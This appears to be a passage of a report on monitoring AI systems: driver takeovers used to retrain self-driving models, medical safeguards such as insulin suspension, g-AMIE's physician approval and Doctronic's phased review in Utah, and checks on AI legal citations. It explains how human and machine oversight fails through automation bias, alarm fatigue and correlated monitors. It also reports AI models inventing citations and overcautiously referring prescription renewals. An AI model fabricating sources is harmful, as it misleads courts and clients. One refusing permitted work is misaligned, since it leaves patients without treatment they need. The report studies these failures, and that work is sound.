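| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

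Direct imitation helped overall, so even uncorrected takeovers contain useful information. It did lower success when another vehicle cut in and when the car had to bypass an obstacle. Late corrections could explain these drops, since a cut-in leaves little time to respond. But the net losses were five scenes for cut-ins and one for obstacles, which could be due to chance.

Training on the refined examples worked better than direct imitation in every category. In one scene, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The deployed model braked at up to 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at up to 3.8 m/s², and almost stopped.

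Further tests indicate where the gain came from. Success was 75.93% when corrections were shifted by up to 1.5 s and 81.48% when they were shifted by up to 2.5 s, which fits the view that many drivers took control at least two seconds after a correction should have begun. Success was also higher when the scorer was trained on the weaker assumption (81.39%) than when it was trained to treat the driver's recorded path as better than the model's alternatives (76.31%).

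Differences of two or three points in these comparisons may partly reflect the settings, since increasing the number of random variations from three to five lowered success to 78.62% for no obvious reason. The scorer is also far from exact. On recordings of expert driving without takeovers, the path it chose differed from the expert's by an average of 1.56 m over six seconds, while the closest available path differed by 0.33 m.

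In the tests, the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. If the retrained car brakes earlier than the original, a real driver behind it would slow down, but the recorded one does not. A real oncoming driver might also stop or swerve when the car pulls out. The success rates could therefore be too low in some scenes and too high in others.

All the test scenes also came from takeovers, so the study does not show whether the model improved at handling dangers that drivers missed, or whether retraining caused new failures in ordinary traffic. It could have, since the retraining Guan and Li used for comparison made 593 previously safe scenarios unsafe. The scorer also replaces examples only in the last six seconds before a takeover, so the decision to pass the bus, made eight seconds before, would remain in the data as good driving.

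### Training on takeovers by a computer

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also train a driving model to act before the point of takeover. Their model writes a short statement of what it intends to do and why, then plans a path to match. They trained it in CARLA, where the supervisor was a rule-based program with complete information about the traffic. The program took over for 2.5 s in three situations:

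- The car should have slowed down behind another vehicle but had not responded for half a second.
- At its current speed, the car would hit something within a second.
- The car was stuck in dense traffic because it had missed chances to change lanes.

The collision rule can act too late. At 15 m/s, a car one second from a stationary obstacle has 15 m left, but needs 18.75 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². The researchers therefore also used the second before each takeover. They had no correct path for that second, so they trained the model only to write a suitable warning, such as one saying it should stop now to avoid a collision. Because the model bases its path on what it writes, an earlier warning can lead to earlier braking.

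The share of routes the model completed without a violation rose from 64.84% to 73.73% after three rounds of training. In tests after the first round, takeover data alone raised this share to 68.52%, and further additions to the data changed it little. Adding data from the second before each takeover mainly increased the safety margin, with the average time to a collision rising from 7.53 s to 7.99 s.

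The model did best when 20% of its training examples came from takeovers and the rest from the original training set. Performance fell as the share of takeovers rose above that, and was worst when the model trained on takeovers alone. A model also needs examples of ordinary driving, or it may lose what it had already learned.

The experiment provides little evidence about human drivers, because the takeovers came from a program that follows fixed rules. Unlike a person, the program does not get distracted or take over because it enjoys driving, and it applies the same threshold every time. The results therefore show what a developer could achieve with consistent takeovers. The program also had information about traffic that the model's single front camera could not capture, which the researchers suggest is why later rounds brought smaller gains. Human drivers would cause the same problem.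 When a driver brakes for something outside the cameras' view, the policy cannot connect the correction to anything in its input.

### Takeovers per mile as a measure of safety

Developers and journalists often use the distance between takeovers to judge how well a policy drives. Zhou and colleagues, for example, cite an average of 47,000 km per takeover for automated vehicles in the United States. The number of takeovers in a given distance is

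takeovers = dangerous moments × share in which the driver takes over + takeovers for other reasons

Only the number of dangerous moments measures the policy's safety. The invented log has 2,100 takeovers in a million miles, or one every 476 miles. Suppose the policy stays the same, but drivers trust it more and pay less attention. They now take over in 400 of the 1,000 dangerous moments, and 800 times for other reasons. The average distance between takeovers rises to 833 miles, an apparent improvement of 75%, while the number of dangerous moments without a takeover doubles from 300 to 600.

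The measure can also get worse when the policy gets safer. Suppose an update halves the dangerous moments to 500, and drivers still take over in 70% of them. If the new version also brakes less smoothly, takeovers for other reasons might rise to 2,000. Drivers would then take over once every 426 miles, more often than before the update.

Tesla appears to track a measure of this kind. Former employees told Reuters that figures such as how often drivers needed to intervene could change with each software update, according to a summary by the technology news site TechSpot. One compared the movement to the stock market. The employees also described hundreds of workers in Utah who label recordings from customers' cars, including missed hazards and last-second takeovers, to train Tesla's networks.

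These accounts are second-hand and give no figures for the measure itself. The ups and downs might mean that some updates made the software worse. They might also come from the drivers, because people who test the limits of a new version take over more often for the first few days. To tell these explanations apart, Tesla would need to compare versions on the same roads with similarly attentive drivers.

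Takeovers also make crashes harder to count. TechSpot reports that Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving if the system was active within five seconds before it, while federal rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over ten seconds before a crash, the event counts as a Full Self-Driving crash under the federal rule but only as a takeover in Tesla's figures.

A developer with cabin cameras could calculate the takeover rate separately for times when the driver was watching the road. This would remove much of the effect of falling attention, but it would not show whether an attentive driver chose not to take over because the manoeuvre was safe or because they had learned to tolerate it.

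## Monitors in healthcare: devices, treatment policies and advice systems

An insulin overdose can become dangerous within an hour, while a wrongly renewed prescription may cause harm over months. Medical systems also differ in how much they learn from people. Most automated insulin pumps calculate doses from a model of the body and use little or no human feedback. Treatment policies for hospital patients learn from records of what clinicians did. Medical chatbots use language models that developers have tuned on human preferences, sometimes with extra labels from medical staff.

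### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures or unconsciousness. An automated insulin system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a program that adjusts the dose every few minutes.

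The simplest safeguard is a dose cap. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 2 mmol/L and the target is 6 mmol/L. At a reading of 14, the program calculates a dose of (14 − 6)/2 = 4 units. If the sensor is wrong and the true level is 8, four units could be fatal. A cap of one unit per dose would not prevent this, because the reading would still be high a few minutes later and the pump would give another unit. Designers therefore also limit the total insulin still active in the body. With a limit of 1.5 units, glucose falls from 8 to 5, which is safe. But if the reading of 14 was correct, glucose falls only to 11 before the pump can give more.

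The other main safeguard is suspension, in which the pump stops delivering insulin. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the problem in children and adolescents, describes two versions. In the older one, the pump sounds an alarm when glucose is low and suspends delivery for up to two hours if the user does not respond. A newer pump, the MiniMed 640G, acts on a prediction. It suspends delivery when two conditions hold:

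- The reading is no more than 3.9 mmol/L above a low limit that the patient has set.
- The pump predicts that within 30 minutes the reading will be no more than 1.1 mmol/L above that limit.

With a low limit of 3.5, a reading of 6.5 meets the first condition. If glucose is falling by 0.07 mmol/L a minute, the pump predicts 4.4 in half an hour. This is below 4.6, so the pump suspends delivery.

Suspension cannot remove insulin that the pump has already delivered. If the person in the example is at 5 mmol/L with two units still active, their glucose is heading for 1 mmol/L whatever the pump does. They are outside the pump's recoverable set and need sugar, so the pump also has to alert someone.

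*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a randomised trial in which 36 adults used an automated system for 12 days and a pump with a sensor but no automated dosing for another 12. Participants' glucose was in the target range 69% of the time with the automated system and 61% with the pump, a difference of almost two hours a day. The automated system also reduced the time below 3.9 mmol/L from 3.5% to 1.6%, or from about 50 minutes a day to 23. For safety, the researchers had made the dosing program less aggressive than an earlier version.

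These systems still rely on their users. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System Pivotal* found that users in a trial of a later MiniMed system initiated 78% of the bolus insulin (the larger doses for meals and corrections), and the system added the other 22% automatically. If a user forgets to enter a meal, the system responds after glucose has begun to rise.

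### When the glucose sensor fails

If the sensor signal disappears, the pump typically returns to a fixed rate that the patient and clinician programmed. The automated system in the 36-person trial was operational 90.2% of the time, so people needed another way to control their glucose for more than two hours a day on average. A fixed rate is a reasonable fallback because many pumps work that way without automation.

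A wrong sensor reading is harder to detect than a missing one. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* describes a feasibility trial with 18 patients, one of whom had a sensor that read 75 to 175 mg/dL (about 4 to 10 mmol/L) too low on two consecutive checks. If a patient's true level is 11 mmol/L and the sensor reads 4, the pump will withhold insulin from someone who needs it. The dosing program and the suspension rule use the same sensor, so a sensor error makes both fail. Scheduled finger-prick tests revealed the error in the trial because they measured glucose independently of the sensor, but patients at home may test less often.

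After two hours of suspension, the pump resumes the programmed rate even if the reading is still low, which limits the harm from a sensor that reads too low. The dose caps limit the harm from a sensor that reads too high. Neither rule depends on identifying the faulty sensor.

The evidence that withholding insulin is safe is weaker than the evidence that it prevents hypoglycaemia. *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of suspension systems with 1,130 participants. Seven of the eight main reports used hypoglycaemia as their primary outcome, which measures the benefit of withholding insulin, not the harm. *Fear of hypoglycemia* cites a study of 21 children in which predictive suspension did not increase ketoacidosis, but 21 children are too few to rule out a rare harm. Even if none of them had developed ketoacidosis,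 the risk could still be as high as 14% by the 3/n rule.

### Treatment policies learned from hospital records

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published a treatment policy called the AI Clinician for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The researchers sorted the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions into 750 patient states and 25 combinations of the two treatments, with one decision every four hours. The policy learned from the clinicians' recorded actions, with a reward if the patient was alive 90 days later and a penalty otherwise.

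In records from other hospitals, patients were least likely to die when their doctors gave the doses the policy would have chosen. This does not show that those doses prevented deaths. A doctor may give less vasopressor to a patient who looks better than the chart suggests, and that patient is already more likely to survive. If the records omit what the doctor saw, the policy can learn to favor low doses that were a sign of mild illness rather than an effective treatment.

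Evaluating such a policy from old records is also difficult, because the records show only what happened under the doctors' choices. If doctors agree with the policy on half of all decisions, and a patient's treatment involves 18 decisions over three days, the chance that they agree on all 18 is 0.5¹⁸, or about one in 262,000. Records of 17,000 admissions would therefore probably include no complete example of the policy's treatment. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but then a few patients may determine most of the result. Omer Gottesman and colleagues raised both problems in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019).

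Later studies tested learned policies on patients, with clinicians as the monitors. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Guangyu Wang and colleagues trained an insulin-dosing policy on hospital records, then tried it on 16 inpatients under physicians' supervision. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The trial had no control group, so ordinary hospital care could account for some of the fall. Insulin dosing is an easier test than sepsis treatment because the physician can see the effect of a dose within hours and correct the next one.

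### Outcomes that appear too late

A monitor meant to stop a wrong dose on day 1 has to use an early sign, such as blood pressure or urine output, because a death on day 30 comes too late to trigger it. But early signs can be misleading. For example, a high dose of vasopressor raises blood pressure, so a monitor that checks only blood pressure would register an improvement even if the drug was cutting off blood flow to the patient's fingers or gut.

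When outcomes appear late, people also take longer to discover that a monitor is missing something. If a system renews 100 prescriptions a day and a harmful renewal takes 30 days to make someone ill, the system will have issued another 3,000 renewals before anyone sees the first case. Even then, doctors may attribute the illness to the patient's existing condition. Before illnesses appear, reviewers can check each decision against clinical guidelines, but this doesn't show whether the decision harmed the patient.

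### A chatbot that waits for a physician

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, that may question patients but not advise them. A physician has to approve any diagnosis or treatment plan before the patient sees it. The guardrailed version, g-AMIE, works as follows:

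1. A dialogue agent asks about symptoms and medical history.
2. A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient receives it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the guardrail agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts.
3. A third agent writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the transcript, edits the note and the message, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

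All the agents run on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers refined the guardrail's instructions using conversations that medical students had labelled for advice, and did not train a new model on the physicians' edits.

In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, g-AMIE gave no individual advice in 90.0%, so the guardrail failed in six consultations. Under the same restriction, nurse practitioners and physician assistants gave none in 91.7% of scenarios, and primary care physicians gave none in 71.7%. By an automatic rating, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians. The researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who were not used to working under this restriction.

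The supervising physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Most of the diagnoses were already right, which left little to improve, but this does not explain why the edits more often made them worse. Independent evaluators approved of the physician's final decision in only half the scenarios.

A physician who reads a transcript also depends on the questions the chatbot asked. If it never asked a patient about blood in their stool, the physician may not realise that the answer is missing. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the red-flag symptoms that examiners considered important, more than either group of clinicians did. Evaluators found too little information in 6.7% of cases, so the gaps often did not matter, at least in these scenarios. Reviewing a case took physicians around 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier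 study.

### A language model that monitors the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and a language model monitors them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the system, AI Consult, over 39,849 visits. Some of the researchers work for Penda and others for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, GPT-4o. Penda wrote instructions for the model that included local guidelines and examples of serious and minor errors, but did not retrain it.

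The check starts when the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green result needs no action. A yellow one shows a bell, which the clinician can ignore. A red one opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18, which, combined with the 16% reduction, implies diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Safety reports included no case in which the tool's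 advice actively caused harm.

A correct alarm can come too late in a clinic even when no patient is in immediate danger, just as it can on a road when a car no longer has room to stop. Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. For the same reason, Penda chose a fast model over one that reasoned for longer.

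### Alarm fatigue

When most alarms are false or trivial, people start to ignore all of them. Monitors for rare dangers produce mostly false alarms, as an earlier section explained, and hospitals have long had this problem. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

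Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts for outpatients, and reviewers considered roughly half of those overrides appropriate. By these figures, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts. A hospital that measured only the override rate could not tell whether its monitor raised too many alerts or its clinicians dismissed too many correct ones.

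Clinicians at Penda used an early version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. During testing of the later version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. Gaps in the patient's history also caused too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those gaps but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, because a diagnosis depends on them. The share of visits with an initial red result fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues think clinicians learned to avoid the errors, which is a better way to reduce alarms than raising the threshold. Even so, a tool that interrupts a third of visits may be hard to sustain.

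### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. State and federal law do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system may renew 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled drugs, start a treatment or change one. After verifying the patient's identity and a photograph of the medicine's label, it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It has to refer the case to a physician when:

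- a national prescription network shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the information conflicts, or the case is more complex than a preset threshold allows
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

A second layer of software checks for departures from medical guidelines, and another language model reviews every conversation. Both depend largely on what the patient told the first system, so all three may miss a new kidney problem if the patient does not mention it. The state has since tightened the requirements on access to health records, according to slides for the licensing board in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

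The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In phase 1, the physician is a runtime monitor. In phase 2, a prompt review can still keep the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply, but it cannot prevent an allergic reaction to the first tablet. Phase 3 is mainly an audit, since physicians review at most one in ten approved renewals. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected in a letter to the state that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous.

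The patient numbers are small for the confidence phase 3 requires. If 250 patients pass without a serious error, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the serious error rate. After 1,250 patients without one, the upper bound is 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages would give these numbers:

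| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 (thought it overcautious) |

Judged by the reviewing physicians' decisions, the system missed 65 of the 258 cases that needed more attention, or 25%. A second physician looked at the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the system, so at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Counting only the renewals that neither approved leaves about 22 misses, or 10%. This count favours the system, because a second opinion could clear a disputed renewal, but nobody sought one for the renewals the first physician had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

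Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it referred too cautiously. This would use physicians' judgements as feedback, with the usual risk that fewer false alarms will mean more misses. ACDIS's *News: Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* quotes the state's comment that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

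The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. That argument is good for phase 1 but does not apply to phase 3.

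After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that someone could deliberately exploit. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal in October 2026. The state has removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

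Utah has approved a system from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' weekly, and at least 10% monthly after that. The shorter review is easier to justify here because the likely side effects, such as redness or peeling, are mild and visible. A physician selected by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

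### When withholding treatment causes harm

A medical system can endanger a patient who needs treatment by refusing to act. Stopping a vasopressor because a sensor reading looks suspicious could let a sepsis patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes. A better fallback would keep the last dose running and call a nurse, unless that dose was itself wrong.

Doctronic's list includes metoprolol, which can cause chest pain or a heart attack if stopped suddenly, and apixaban, a blood thinner that prevents strokes. If the software cannot verify the patient or read the label, the agreement requires it to say that it cannot help and to provide an email address for technical support. That is not a fallback for someone with two tablets left. The system refers medical concerns to a physician, but this works only if one answers before the tablets run out. At 10,000 requests a day and the pilot's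 referral rate of 28%, physicians would receive 2,800 cases a day, and a shortage of reviewers would create a queue like the one for Waymo's cars.

A designer could reduce the harm by authorising a few days' supply while the patient waits. The agreement does not provide for this, since its shortest renewal is 30 days. A short supply would also be wrong for some patients, such as one whose blood thinner is already causing bleeding.

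Withholding advice can also be dangerous. g-AMIE's guardrail covers referrals and recommendations as well as diagnoses, so if applied strictly it would stop the system from telling a patient with signs of a heart attack to go to hospital at once. The designer needs to add an exception for emergencies, but it only works if the chatbot recognises the emergency, and a chatbot that asks about only two thirds of the red flags will sometimes fail to.

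The safe default therefore varies with the treatment and the patient. A patient can wait a week for an acne cream and often an hour or two for insulin, which is why a time-limited suspension of insulin works. Delaying a vasopressor or a warning about a heart attack may be the most dangerous choice.

### Whether a clinician is a sufficient fallback

Developers often present a clinician's approval as the final safeguard. A clinician can question the patient, notice something missing from the record, and take legal responsibility. But approval prevents harm only if clinicians reject wrong advice, and experiments show that many do not.

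Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Training physicians to use AI may not stop them from following wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in this group and 84.9% in the other, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases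 that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 28 points. Physicians treating real patients might be more careful, but they would also have less time.

Clinicians also wrongly reject a system's output. Penda's clinicians ignored correct advice, and the physicians supervising g-AMIE often made its diagnoses worse. A clinician who rejects more of a system's advice will catch more of its mistakes but also overrule more of its correct answers. When the system is right more often than the clinician, requiring the clinician's approval can lower the average quality of care even while it prevents some serious errors.

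Utah's figures do not show how well its physicians handle this. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and, according to the state's slides, agree with the system about as often as with each other. These numbers could result from examining every case carefully or from approving anything plausible. The state could find out by adding invented requests with known dangers to the review queue and counting how many the physicians stop. It could also ask some physicians to decide before they see the system's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them, but this would take up much of the time the system is meant to save.

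## Monitors in legal work: citations, document review and judges' overrides

Early detection (premise 2) is easier in legal work than on a road or in intensive care, because a lawyer usually has hours or days to check a machine's draft. But the harm can be hard to undo once the lawyer files or sends the draft. A court may base a ruling on a false statement, and an opponent who has read a confidential document cannot forget it. A wrongly detained defendant does not get the lost days back. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018) found that pretrial detention also makes defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them plead guilty, and less likely to have a formal job afterwards.

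### Checking a citation in four steps

US courts follow earlier judgments, so lawyers cite those judgments to support their claims. A citation such as 995 F.2d 348 gives the volume, series and page where a judgment begins. A language model can write a string in this format that matches no judgment, or the wrong one. A full check has four steps:

1. The case exists, and its name and number belong together.
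2. Any quotation appears in the judgment.
3. The judgment supports the point for which the lawyer cites it.
4. The judgment is still good law, meaning that no later court or legislature has overturned it.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked language models with search tools to find them. Most of the models found over 80% of the step 1 errors, which include mismatched citations as well as invented ones. In a separate experiment, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* as 995 F.2d 348, which is the citation for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A simple program that looks up the number and compares the names would catch this mismatch.

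Such a program's accuracy depends on its database. CourtListener, a free collection of US judgments, returned nothing for 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25% because it more often looked for the case elsewhere.

Step 2 compares two texts. GPT-5 caught 95% of the quotations in which the researchers had swapped a word or two for synonyms, and an exact text search of the full judgment would catch all of them. But about a fifth of the judgments the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 caught only 53% of wrong page references.

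For step 3, the checker has to understand the judgment. GPT-5 caught 83% of the misstated cases, but only 41% of its flags marked a real error. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were right. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error, so a larger share of the flags would be false in a careful lawyer's brief.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when no available case supports the point. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) came from the case cited in the passage. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models that generate text chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Jev, whose use in judging driving plans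 is described in an earlier section, did so in 30%, but it rejected the correct holding in 26% of the questions that had one.

A second model can serve as a monitor here. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when another model, pplx-decider, gave the same one. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, while unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. So about half the time that Gemini chose a wrong holding, the second model chose the same one, even though the two models come from different companies. Some overlap is inevitable with only six options, but this is far more than premise 4 allows.

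For step 4, lawyers use citators, commercial services that list later judgments criticising or overruling a case. Software can find these entries reliably if the citator is up to date. Someone still has to decide whether the entries matter, because a court can overrule a case on one point and leave the rest valid. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority has to support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of proceedings. CourtListener does not record whether a judgment is still good law, so people who rely on free sources have little help with this step.

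A machine can therefore do the first two steps reliably if it has a complete database. For the other two, it can flag doubtful citations for a lawyer to check, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a citation is sound.

### The Stanford test and later measurements

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools that their sellers had promoted as a solution to invented citations. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first search a legal database and then have a language model answer from the documents they find. The researchers registered 202 questions in advance and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

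| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Many of the errors occurred at steps 3 and 4. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in a decision on fraudulent loans. On a trial question outside the main test, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A link to a real judgment satisfies step 1, but the answer can still misstate the judgment or rely on overruled law.

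These figures are out of date because the products have changed since spring 2024. They also didn't represent everyday use, because a third of the questions concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and another tenth contained a false premise.

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a benchmark from October 2025, tested four products and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The four products scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi, which makes one of them, reports 80% accuracy for its product and 71% for the lawyers. A lawyer is the usual fallback, and those tested got a substantial share of the answers wrong. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing, so the study does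 not show how far the tools in the Stanford test have improved.

Newer versions of a general chatbot can make more citation errors than older ones. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations for errors at step 1. The error rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a one in five chance of containing at least one error at a rate of 1.2%, and about a three in four chance at 6.6%.

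### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about material that AI invented. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so the database leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. It also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI.

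Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 concerned people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors. In 53% the case did not exist, in 20% the quotation was false, and in 26% the filing misrepresented a real case. Steps 1 and 2 would have caught most of the first two groups. The third may be larger than it appears, because a judge can detect an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to see that the filing misrepresents it.

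The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models, and he told Robert there are not that many cases, "all things considered". The fall could also mean that judges have stopped writing about routine examples, or that the remaining errors are harder to notice. In Canada, the count is still rising. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), which uses a different database, reports 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 from January to September 2026.

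Lawyers on both sides of a case can miss fabricated quotations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because nearly all the quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. It refused to make him pay the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either. Two months later, another panel of the court agreed with *Noland* that "attorneys must check every citation to make sure the case exists", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors* (2025).

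The second ruling concerned a judge's own order. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how a law clerk at a federal court in Mississippi used a generative AI tool to draft a temporary order against a state law on teaching about diversity. The published order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, quoted invented passages from the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. The district court called these errors clerical. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed, cancelled the later injunction and gave the case to another judge.

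### Whether a duty to verify is a fail-safe

The court's filing system accepts a document even if the lawyer has not read the cases it cites. The duty to verify is therefore not a fail-safe, because a fail-safe would hold the document back until someone had checked it.

The duty can do more than assign blame, since the prospect of a penalty gives lawyers a reason to check. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs ten minutes to check each of 20 citations, at a total cost of $1,000. In Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. A lawyer who thought only about money would skip the check if the chance of such a penalty was below one in three. Most lawyers also care about their reputation and their licence, but enforcement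 is uneven. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of wrong and invented citations.

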